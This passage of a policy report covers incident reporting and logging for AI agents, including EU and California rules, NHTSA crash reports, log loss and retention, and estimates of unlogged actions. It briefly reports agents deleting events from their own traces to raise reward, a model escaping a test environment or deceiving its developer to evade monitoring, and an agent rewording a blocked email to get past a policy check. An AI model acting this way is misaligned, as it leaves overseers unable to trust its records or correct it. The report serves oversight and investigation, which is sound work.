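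The EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, which have a separate reporting duty under the AI Act. Companies that sign the code promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. This report should cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, adds a root cause analysis that includes the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. Of the four sets of rules, the code comes closest to covering the evidence an investigator of an AI agent would need.

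Both European schemes are designed to make reporting less threatening. According to the Article 73 form, submitting it isn't a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. The Commission has also published a form for general-purpose models, and using it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary. Unlike the waiver for American pilots, neither statement exempts a company from penalties.

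The Commission has also tried to limit duplicate reports. Financial firms already report major technology incidents under another EU law. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they would need to report an incident again under the AI Act only if it affected fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision might. Neither European scheme appears to have published figures on blank or redacted entries.

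### California's four fields

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained a model with very large amounts of computing power. It requires only four things on the state's reporting form: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain" description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

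The list doesn't include the model's name or version. A developer might put them in the description, but can answer all four questions without them. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more later, but the law does not require a final report that identifies the cause.

Few developers could find this form too long, so any under-reporting would more likely come from the definition of an incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The bill's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke out of a test environment and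 into another company's systems without injuring anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report it as a loss of control, but might still have to report it under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

The narrower definition saves companies work, but it excludes many near misses, much as some US hospitals' high thresholds excluded less serious harm.

The public can't see the reports because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The state must publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027, so there are no figures yet. Those totals may not show how many companies named the model or explained the cause.

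### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has the longest experience with a compulsory form. Its order covers vehicles that can drive themselves in at least some conditions, and vehicles whose driver assistance steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

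NHTSA's current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives companies five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

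The form used before June 2025 dealt with missing information unusually well, because readers could tell whether a company lacked the information or had withheld it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the public data, lists separate fields for the version of the automation system, its hardware and its software. Each field had one box to mark the answer as unknown and another to claim that it was confidential. Researchers could use the data NHTSA publishes every month to calculate how often companies used each box, but no published analysis appears to have done so.

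The order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are among the most useful items for finding a cause. If a self-driving car hits a stationary lorry in fog and the company redacts all three, the public can learn where and when the crash happened, but not whether the car was designed to drive in fog, how it responded, or whether the same version had crashed before. NHTSA still receives the full answers. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

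### What NHTSA cut

NHTSA has also made its reporting requirements lighter. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Companies have more time to report some crashes.
- They no longer report many minor crashes, such as one in which another driver causes less than $1,000 of damage to a stationary self-driving car.
- Usually only one company has to report each crash.
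- They no longer send updates when they have nothing new to add, or monthly reports to confirm that they had no crashes.
- The form no longer has fields that NHTSA considers unnecessary for safety.

NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from an earlier estimate of 31,319. Of the 12,111-hour reduction, 5,639 hours come from types of work that NHTSA eliminated. Another part comes from better estimates and companies' growing experience, so the total reduction doesn't measure how much time the shorter form saves. A report still takes about two hours, including an hour for an engineer and 20 minutes for a lawyer, which is four times NASA's estimate for a pilot's safety report. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year.

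Several organisations and individuals asked for more information, such as the total distance each company's vehicles travel, the timing of traffic lights, and near misses. NHTSA refused, describing the order as an early warning system whose reports need only enough detail to show which crashes deserve further investigation. If it suspects that a traffic light played a part in a crash, it can use its legal power to demand answers from the company. The editors of a public database don't have that power, so if they leave out a field, the information may be lost for good.

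NHTSA's decision to shorten the form is informative because the agency had read thousands of reports by then and could judge which ones had helped its investigations. But it has not published a comparison of how many defects it found with the longer and shorter forms, and it also had a reason to reduce the work for companies. Its decision therefore doesn't prove that the removed fields had no value.

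### When companies report late or not at all

Companies can also fail to report a crash because they don't know about it. Consumer Reports describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned about one of them two weeks later from a social media post, and about the other a month later, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford's vehicles sent the company data for evaluating the system, but Ford had not designed those transmissions to include crashes.

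Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies look for crashes if they have the technology to detect them. NHTSA kept its existing rule, which requires a company to report a crash once it hears of it from any source. This rule gives companies little reason to collect data that would create more reporting work.

Other companies have known about crashes and reported them late or inaccurately. NHTSA opened an inquiry in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), into numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA also notes on its website that companies had confused self-driving systems with driver assistance, and that it was working with them to correct the data.

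Better automatic recording seems to help companies write fuller first reports. NHTSA expects that companies will update 9% of five-day reports about driver assistance, but only 4% of those about self-driving vehicles, which usually have more sensors and send back more data.

### A detailed compulsory form or a short open one

A detailed compulsory form can collect information that outsiders don't have, such as the model version, which a developer can look up in seconds but a member of the public may never find. Penalties also give companies a reason to answer.

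Mandatory reporting has drawbacks beyond the time each report takes. Companies that have to report will argue for a narrow definition of an incident, as opponents of SB 53 did, and are likely to have lawyers check what they write. They may also admit less to a regulator that can fine them.

A short open form can reveal incidents that companies overlook or decide not to report. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff filed most of the reports that revealed new incidents, but patients, their families and risk managers revealed others. Open reporting can also add detail to known events. In the wildlife collision data they discuss, air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other people had filed.

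Even NHTSA, with its compulsory form and large fines, checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and drivers' complaints. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied had reporting systems beyond independent databases. Nobody appears to have compared independent databases with official reporting for AI, but this experience favours using both. Members of the public can describe what happened to them, and companies can supply the system's version, logs and change history.

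A compulsory report form can still lack detail. The four fields required by California's SB 53 give the state little more technical information than a newspaper might have. Companies could reasonably add the model's name and version, since they already know both.

The two kinds of report are most useful if someone can match them. If a user reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, and the developer separately reports a faulty update, an investigator needs the date and the system's name to connect the reports. Both fields are optional on the OECD's form. The form could require both but accept "unknown" or an approximate date, so that people without this information could still report.

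## Where automatic logging stops

A company can put the model version or the chain of events on an official form only if its logs still contain them. A log entry usually passes through several programs before it reaches an investigator and can be lost at any point, even though software ought to keep better records than busy nurses or pilots do.

In the invented housing office case, the agent emails Anna Berg's rent file to a stranger. One piece of code has to detect the email and write an entry, and another has to collect the entries and send them to storage. The office, or a company it pays, then decides what to mask, how long to keep the rest and who may read it.

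### Between the event and the stored entry

Engineers have to add recording code to every route through which an agent can act. If they add it to the email tool but not to a tool that runs scripts, an email that a script sends gets no entry of its own. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an agent a tool that could carry out many operations in one call, and the agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions. The logs kept the text of each script but had no separate entry for each action. That text may not be enough to establish what happened, since a script that emails every tenant in arrears, for example, need not list the tenants.

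Logs also often leave out the steps around an action. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it. A log with no retry entry doesn't show that there was no retry. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase.

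Entries can also disappear on the way to storage. In Theodoro's live test, one relay program carried entries from the programs that issued the agents' actions, and another carried entries from the services that received them. Theodoro left all the logging software on its default settings and shut both relays down for 15 to 45 seconds. The issuing programs retried sending their entries, then discarded them. The other relay skipped whatever the services had written while it was down. On average, the two logs lost 19% and 30% of the actions. Each run lasted only about two minutes, so these are not normal loss rates, but they show that a brief fault can remove records without anyone intending it.

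To save money, a firm may deliberately store traces from only a sample of runs, which is enough for measuring average speed. If it keeps one run in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of having no trace of a given incident. It could also keep every run that ends in an error, but that wouldn't help with the housing office's email, which the mail server accepted and marked as sent.

The surviving entries are often spread across several companies. The office has the employee's request, the company that runs the model may have the full reasoning text, and a mail provider has the delivery log. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for agents as divided among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that different systems' clocks may also disagree. If the clock on the agent's memory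 service is two minutes fast, the combined logs could show the agent writing a misleading note after the email it caused.

Masking can remove the details that link these logs. Consistent labels such as "address 1" preserve the links within one log, but two companies that assign labels separately can't match their entries unless they share a key.

### How long the logs last

Deletion is easier to foresee than these other losses because providers publish their retention terms. Under the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic in 2025, the provider might have no record of an incident that nobody noticed within a month. Providers revise these terms, so an investigator needs to know which contract terms applied to the customer on the day of the incident.

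Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider stores nothing by default, but the customer can still keep its own log. The housing office could save every request it sends and every response it receives, though it would have to find its own software, since OpenAI's built-in tracing is unavailable to organisations with such an agreement. The log would contain only what the office sends and receives. Some agent products show just a summary of the reasoning text, so if the provider stores nothing, the full text may not survive anywhere.

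Good security practice can also destroy evidence. Bengio and colleagues advise cloud platforms to isolate each agent session and clear its state and memory when it ends. This keeps one session's data out of the next, but deletes anything not saved elsewhere. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the text an attacker uses to manipulate an agent may exist only briefly, before or during the run. They want the agent's full input stored in a tamper-resistant form.

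### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is a less convincing reason for keeping records short than it may seem. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each give an agent 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 5 million tasks a year. Each task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents and takes 20 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens. A token takes up about four bytes, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

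At each step, the model usually receives all the earlier text again. A log that copies every input would therefore contain 580,000 tokens per task, although only 50,000 of them are new. A browser agent might also save a half-megabyte screenshot at each step.

| | Full input at every step | New text only | New text and screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one task's log | 2.3 MB | 0.2 MB | 10.2 MB |
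| Logs from one year | 11.6 TB | 1 TB | 51 TB |
| Monthly cost if the firm keeps logs for six months | $116 | $10 | $510 |
| Monthly cost if the firm keeps logs for two years | $464 | $40 | $2,040 |

These figures are for one uncompressed copy. Backups and a service that makes the logs quick to search would add to the cost. But even at ten times these prices, keeping two years of full inputs would cost the firm less than $60 per employee per year.

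Storing only the new text takes much less space, but if the scaffolding shortens or rearranges earlier text between steps, an investigator needs a record of those changes to reconstruct what the model received. The inputs are worth preserving because they helped GPT-4o find the decisive step in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. The new text from one task is about 37,500 words, which would take a person two and a half hours to read. At $5 per million tokens, having a model read the new text from every task would cost $1.25 million a year. A firm can reduce the amount of reading by searching for warning signs first, as Anthropic did with its test transcripts, but only if it knows what to search for.

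### The privacy case for keeping less

Logs also copy personal data. The housing office may allow only a few staff to open Anna Berg's rent file, but a full trace puts her income and bank details where engineers can read them. The copy may remain after the office has deleted the original. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation.

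Most of this data will never help an investigation. If 50 of the firm's 5 million tasks led to an investigation, 99.999% of the traces would concern tasks that nobody needed to investigate. A thief who broke into the log store could still read all the traces. Employees who know that their employer keeps everything they type may also switch to an agent that the firm doesn't log.

An investigator would reply that nobody can identify those 50 tasks in advance. The firm can restrict access to a log and relax the restriction later, but it can't restore a log it has deleted. Full records can also protect the people in them. Without the request and the database entry, the housing office might blame its employee for an address that the agent got wrong.

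The two sides disagree most about the content of messages and documents. Times, model versions and linking codes usually reveal less but can still do harm. An entry showing that an employee's agent emailed a cancer clinic is sensitive even without the text of the email.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe a trade-off among the value of logs as evidence, the cost of storing and processing them, and data protection, and they note that researchers have yet to study it in depth. Any particular retention period, such as six months, is therefore a compromise based on little evidence.

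### What the EU's AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk systems. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that the automatic logs be able to cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition that compares people in a crowd with a list of suspects. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. If police stopped the wrong person, an investigator could use these fields to find the image that produced the match and the officer who confirmed it.

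Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles prescribe no fields for AI agents' tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A provider must still log events that serve the article's purposes, but it has a lot of freedom to decide which details to include.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and other laws, in particular data protection law, can change the period. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute explains. When several companies run parts of one agent, each may therefore keep its own logs for the required time without anyone having the whole record.

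None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), this change took effect on 27 July 2026. An assistant that only drafts and sends office emails would probably not count as high-risk, so the logging duties might never apply to it.

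When a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A city that buys software in early 2027 to screen benefit claims might therefore have no duty under the AI Act to keep the software's logs until August 2030.

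The omnibus also lets the European Commission's AI Office order some companies to retain data that the office needs to check their compliance. Such an order can prevent further deletion but can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards could supply some of the detail that the AI Act leaves out. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises a draft of the main international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Under the draft, systems would record events during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The entries would include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. They would also cover errors and how the system handled them, including retries and fallbacks.

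Much of that list concerns errors, but an agent can cause harm without producing one. For example, the email to Anna Berg's namesake or to a mistyped address was sent without an error. The draft includes a sample data structure but no fixed schema, so two companies could follow the standard and still produce logs that are hard to combine. It also recommends long-term storage only for logs that a company needs for regulatory or legal purposes.

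ISO/IEC's draft standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to its cover. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft stage by June. Smith also described a related European standard, EN 18229-1, which is meant to let companies that follow it presume they meet the AI Act's logging requirements. That standard was at an earlier stage, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft for comment dated 28 May. There appears to be no notice that either standard has been published in final form.

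### Logging rules in US agencies

A detailed rule doesn't guarantee good logs, as the US government's experience with ordinary computer systems shows. In August 2021, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, which defined four tiers of event logging and gave federal agencies two years to reach the highest. It also told them to keep most logs in quickly searchable storage for 12 months, then in an archive for another 18.

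In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for reaching the top tier. Their explanations included staff shortages and technical problems with logging. An agency below the top tier may still have kept many useful logs, so the figure doesn't measure how many events went unrecorded. But it suggests that adherence can be poor even when software writes the entries, because staff still have to connect each system, pay for storage and check that the entries arrive.

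### Tamper-evidence and missing entries

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- With no protection, someone can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint calculated from the one before, so a change to any entry breaks the chain.
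- A signed log also has a digital signature, so an outsider can check it without relying on the system that produced it.

None of these levels shows that the log is complete. Suppose an agent sends three emails, but the software records only the first and third. The software calculates the fingerprint in the third email's entry from the first email's entry, so the chain is unbroken. The signature is also valid, but the log is missing the second email.

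Agents can also interfere with their own logs. Theodoro cites a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted events from their traces when asked to, and without being asked when doing so raised their reward. If an agent deletes an event before the software signs the log, the signature protects the shortened version.

Numbering the actions can reveal some gaps. If one trusted component numbers every action and the log jumps from 41 to 43, an entry is missing. But actions that bypass the component get no number, so they leave no gap. In a simulation where 5% of actions bypassed it, Theodoro found that an estimate based on the numbering almost never included the true total.

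### Counting the actions that no log recorded

When no single component numbers every action, an investigator may still be able to estimate how many are missing from the records. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch 100, mark them and put them back, then catch another 50. If 25 of those have marks, about half the fish in the lake are marked, so there are about 200.

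Theodoro applies this method, called capture-recapture, to agents, using two sources. One is telemetry, the logs that software produces while it runs. The other is the end state, meaning the final contents of the agent's environment and the messages the agent sent.

Suppose telemetry contains 80 actions and the end state shows 60, of which 48 are also in telemetry. The end state therefore shows 48 of the 80 actions in telemetry, or 60%. If it shows 60% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two sources together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both:

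missing actions = (end state only × telemetry only) ÷ both = (12 × 32) ÷ 48 = 8

The end state is incomplete too, because a later action can overwrite or undo an earlier one. But a relay failure doesn't affect the end state, so it can show actions that are missing from the telemetry.

Theodoro tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions and shutting down both telemetry relays partway through. A separate program kept the true count, which was between 316 and 353 actions per run. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every source. The table shows the results for 277 runs.

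| Method | Runs in which the result included the true count | Average error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture with telemetry and the end state | 269 | 0.5 too few |
| Capture-recapture with two telemetry logs | 10 | 54.3 too few |
| Gaps in the numbering of requests | 34 | 21.2 too few |
| Counting every action found in any source | 2 | 22.6 too few |
| Treating the agent's own log as complete | 0 | 63.2 too few |

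The first three methods each give a range, which counts as correct if it contains the true count. With the end state, half of the ranges were at most 32 actions wide.

Telemetry alone failed because the two logs lost many of the same actions. About 17% of actions were missing from both logs, compared with the 6% or so expected if the logs had failed independently. Most entries that survived in one log had a match in the other, so the formula estimated that very few actions were missing. Logs that travel through separate relays might do better, since Theodoro deliberately shut both relays down together.

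The main result also needs some caution because Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs for problems such as late calls, mostly when the laptop running the test had gone to sleep or was on battery power. If all 23 count as failures, the score is 269 out of 300, which is not enough to show that the method met Theodoro's 90% target. If the 20 that left a full record are scored normally, the score is 288 out of 300. The runs reused the same sessions on a single test system, and nobody was trying to hide anything. In the study's favour, Theodoro chose the method and the target before these runs and predicted that the method would miss the target.

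Earlier tests with simulated losses showed that the estimate can go wrong without warning. Its range included the true count in only 19% of trials when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state couldn't show, and in 76% when the agent used the script tool and no log listed its actions separately. When 5% of the lines in every log were forged, the range never included the true count.

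Theodoro therefore gives six conditions for using the method, which someone has to check by examining how the system works:

- No trusted counter covers every action, since an investigator could simply read the total from one.
- Investigators can match entries for the same action exactly, preferably by a code that the model can't change.
- At least two logs list the actions on every route separately, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
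- One source is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is.
- That source shows the actions that the other logs lost as often as it shows the rest.
- The range is wide enough to allow for losing many entries in a row.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check because nobody can see all the lost actions. In Theodoro's test, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions missing from both telemetry logs and 60.4% of the others. Theodoro could calculate these figures only because the test had a true count.

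The method also estimates how many actions are missing from both sources but doesn't identify them. In the example with 100 actions, an investigator could examine the 12 that appear only in the end state, but would know nothing about the other eight except that they probably happened. If one of those eight was writing a memory note that the agent later deleted, the housing office would know that its logs were incomplete but not why the agent had used the wrong address.

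## Choosing a short record and adding detail when it is needed

An investigator can estimate how many actions a log has lost but can't recover them, so an organisation has to decide in advance what to record. A simple calculation can help. Let p be the chance that people or software make a record and preserve it until an investigator needs it. Let s be the chance that a preserved record settles the cause. The record's yield is the share of all incidents whose cause it settles:

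yield = p × s

A longer record usually has a higher s and may have a lower p. Its yield is higher than a short record's only if

p(long) ÷ p(short) > s(short) ÷ s(long)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. If investigators can establish half as many causes from a short record as from a long one, the ratio is 0.5, and the long record is better if people keep it more than half as often as they would keep the short one.

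### How much adherence a fuller record can lose

No published study appears to have measured both p and s for the same AI records. Chen and colleagues hid parts of failed agent runs from GPT-4o, and the scores they reported can serve as a proxy for s.

| What the reader has to find | s with outputs and tool logs only | s with the full trace | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | 16% | 28% | 0.57 |
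| Responsible agent | 51% | 62% | 0.82 |

The ratios are the same to two decimal places when the model opens steps one at a time. On these figures, a firm that needs to know which step went wrong should choose full traces even if it gets 40% fewer records. A firm that only needs to know which agent was responsible should choose them only if it loses no more than 18% of its records.

The choice of fields can matter more than their number. In the simulated workflows of Zhu and Pu, no model found the origin of a fault without the fields that record which reference a component chose. The break-even ratio for a record without those fields is zero, so a full record is better however rarely people keep it. But the weakest model found 40% of origins with all seven groups of fields and at least 86% with the best four groups. The ratio for that shorter record is above 2, so it would be better than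 the full record even if people kept both equally often.

The children's hospital that introduced a shorter form provides a rough figure for the other side of the inequality. Its monthly reports rose from 188 to 220, so if the shorter form caused the whole increase, p(long) ÷ p(short) was 188 ÷ 220, or 0.85. That is above both break-even ratios in the table, so the longer record would still have the higher yield. The comparison mixes hospital forms with software traces, and the hospital also trained its staff during the same period. Still, it suggests that adherence has to fall a long way before cutting useful fields makes sense.

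### Adding a follow-up

An organisation can also keep a short record of everything and try to get the full detail when an incident comes to light. If it succeeds in a share q of cases, the yield is

p(short) × [s(short) + q × (s(long) − s(short))]

Suppose p is 0.9 for the short record and 0.6 for the long one, and q is 0.5. These values are invented.

| Approach | Yield for the decisive step | Yield for the responsible agent |
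|---|---|---|
| Short record only | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Long record only | 0.168 | 0.372 |
| Short record with follow-up | 0.198 | 0.509 |

Out of 1,000 incidents, investigators would find the decisive step in 144 with the short record, 168 with the long record and 198 with the follow-up. The long record is better than the short one for finding the step but worse for finding the agent. This is because people keep the long record 67% as often as the short one, which is above the break-even ratio for the step but below the one for the agent. The follow-up is best for both, and for the step it beats the long record when q exceeds 0.22.

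The full detail is available only if somebody notices the incident while the trace still exists and whoever holds the trace hands it over. If the provider deletes traces after 30 days and only half of incidents come to light by then, q can't be higher than 0.5. If the provider keeps traces for six months and 80% of incidents come to light in that time, q could reach 0.8, and the yield for the decisive step would rise from 0.198 to 0.230.

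### Where the calculation misleads

Yield gives every incident the same weight, but the missing records may be from the worst incidents. Suppose 10 of 100 incidents are serious, and staff report all 90 minor ones but, for fear of blame, none of the serious ones. The short record would still have a p of 0.9, and investigators would find about 14 decisive steps, but none in a serious incident. An organisation therefore needs to estimate p separately for serious incidents, which requires a second source, as it did for the US hospitals.

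The calculation also leaves out wrong answers. If the reader always names a step, the 1,000 incidents produce 756 wrong answers with the short record, 702 with the follow-up and 432 with the long record. A firm that replaces a component after every answer might prefer the long record despite its lower yield. Readers could instead say that the evidence is insufficient, but several of the models Zhu and Pu tested often failed to do so.

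The values of s come from traces that software filled in. People filling in a form may leave the extra fields blank or paste in last week's text. Investigators may then identify hardly more causes from the long record than from the short one, or fewer if a false entry points to the wrong cause.

Automatic fields require almost no effort from the user, so p is about the same for both records, and the fuller record has the higher yield if its extra fields help at all. Deletion, privacy rules and broken connections can still lower p, but shortening the form would not prevent that.

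### Event data recorders in cars

Most new cars combine a temporary record with a trigger that preserves it. An event data recorder stores measurements such as speed and braking. During normal driving, it keeps only the last few seconds of data, which it continually overwrites. It saves the data permanently if an airbag inflates or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Manufacturers don't have to install one, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a US rule, estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one.

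Every recorder covered by the rule must store the same 15 data elements. Manufacturers can leave out most of the other elements on the list, but must use the standard format for any they record. Investigators therefore get the same core data, and manufacturers can add to it without making their data harder to compare.

The recorders originally had to save five seconds of data from before a crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA had proposed eight seconds in 2004, but chose five partly because recording more might overload the processor and lose all the data. A later study found that a five-second record missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. SAE International, an engineering association, objected that few of the cases had steering data. NHTSA accepted the study and required 20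 seconds with ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings for each affected measurement from about 10 to about 200.

NHTSA estimates that the upgrade costs only $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but carmakers said the deadline would force expensive redesigns. Their trade association warned that some might switch the recorders off until they had finished the redesigns. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives that risk as one reason for a delay. The requirement will now apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders from September 2028, and to all of them from September 2031.

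We can't tell from the carmakers' warning how many recorders they would have switched off. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, thought the upgrade needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. But since the recorder is voluntary, a demanding rule could reduce p to zero for some models. NHTSA also couldn't estimate how many lives the extra data would save, so it had no firm figure to weigh against that risk.

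The trigger can also miss crashes. A car that hits a pedestrian may not slow down enough to reach the threshold, and the recorder may then overwrite the data. An insurance research institute suggested that recorders also save their data when automatic emergency braking activates. NHTSA left the trigger unchanged because the rule dealt only with how long and how often recorders take readings.

### Log20 and the choice of automatic entries

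Even an automatic entry slows the program slightly and gives investigators more to read. In *Log20*, Zhao, Rodrigues and colleagues (2017) built a tool that chooses where a program should write log entries when it can write only a few. A program can take many paths through its code, depending on the request it handles, and an entry at a well-chosen point shows which one it took.

The tool measures the uncertainty about the path as entropy:

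H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of requests that follow path i. An entropy of H is equivalent to 2ᴴ equally likely paths, so an entropy of 3 is equivalent to eight. The user sets a limit, such as two entries per request, and the tool looks for the positions that leave the least entropy.

In HDFS, a system for storing very large files, fewer than two entries per request reduced the entropy from 6.41 to 0.91, equivalent to going from about 85 equally likely paths to about 2. The tool needed 0.22 entries per request to match the information in the developers' own log, which used 3.87. Further entries helped less and less.

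Knowing the path did not make failures much easier to explain. Zhao and colleagues examined 41 real HDFS failures and judged that the tool's entries would help with 28 and the developers' entries with 27. In one failure where only the developers' log helped, the vital clue was the size of a block of data. The tool put an entry in the right place but left out the size because the program never used that number to choose a path.

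The tool would also fail to identify the cause of the housing office's misdirected email, for the same reason. The agent follows the same path, looking up the tenant and sending the email, whichever of the five causes is responsible. An investigator needs to know the values the agent used, such as the address and where it came from.

The tool's treatment of unusual events is more useful for agents. It adds entries to all the code that never ran during a sample of normal use, which adds almost no overhead until that code runs. Entries in such code helped with 22 of the 28 failures. An agent's operator could likewise keep short records of routine actions and full records of actions the agent has never taken before.

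### Pointers, triggers and questions for agents

An agent's operator could keep a short record of every action and store the full trace separately. The short record would contain a pointer to the trace, a fingerprint for checking that nobody has altered it, and the date the software will delete it. Because the short record contains less personal data, the operator could keep it for years and delete most traces after a month or two.

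A trigger would make the system keep the traces that matter for longer. Software can easily react to errors, refused permissions and alerts from a monitor, but the email to the wrong address causes none of these. Complaints and users' attempts to recall an email or undo a change should therefore also extend retention. Staff could have a button for this, like the incident button in the Amsterdam intensive care unit.

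The trigger should preserve more than the run in which the harm occurred. The agent's error may have started in an earlier run, just as a driver's steering often started before the five seconds that were recorded. If the agent relied on a memory note, the software should also preserve the trace of the run that wrote the note.

Investigators can ask follow-up questions, as NASA does when it calls pilots, to learn what no log contains, such as what an employee meant by a vague request. They can also ask for the fuller technical records that Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep, but this works only if the company is not free to refuse.

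Investigators can also get answers by re-running the system. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for organisations that want to add a safety check to an agent, rather than for incident investigation. The log of 7,200 runs couldn't show what the agent would do after a check blocked an action, because this had never happened. But the researchers had saved copies of the agent's environment, and they re-ran only the runs that the new check would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as live tests. More runs could not have made up for a missing field, such as whether harm came before or after the point where a check would have stopped the agent.

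### A core record of eleven fields

The core record proposed here has eleven fields. Software fills in nine of them whenever an agent changes something outside itself, writes to its memory or passes a task to another agent. People fill in the other two only after something has gone wrong.

| Field | Who or what fills it in | Evidence that it helps find causes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent record number, and a code shared with other logs | Logging software | Moderate: a test of linking labels, and the Hugging Face investigation |
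| Time | Logging software | Limited: essential for putting events in order, but not tested alone |
| Versions of the model, system prompt, settings and tools | Logging software | Limited: tested only as part of a larger group |
| Agent or component that acted | Logging software | Fairly strong: tests with artificial faults |
| Person or system it acted for, and the permission or approval it used | Permission server | Limited: expert judgement and gaps in public cases |
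| Action chosen, with its exact target | Software outside the agent | Fairly strong: tests with artificial faults |
| Source of each important value | Software outside the agent | Fairly strong: tests with artificial faults |
| Result, with the target that the tool used | Tool or receiving system | Mixed: good for detecting failures, poor for finding their origin by itself |
| Pointer to the full trace, with its fingerprint and deletion date | Storage software | Moderate for the trace, none for the pointer |
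| What went wrong, and when somebody noticed | Person reporting it | Limited: long use in medicine and aviation |
| The AI's role in the event | Analyst | Limited: use in one registry |

The three "fairly strong" ratings are based on Zhu and Pu's result, which held when they repeated the test on new runs with the same kind of artificial fault. With only these three groups of fields and the final check, the models found 76% to 99% of the faults' origins.

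Software can record most of this automatically. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) recommends that a trace show each agent's identity, the decisions of safety checks, the messages between agents, and the time and status of every step. The study's tracing software recorded these details and produced 64 entries for one representative run, far more than a person would enter by hand.

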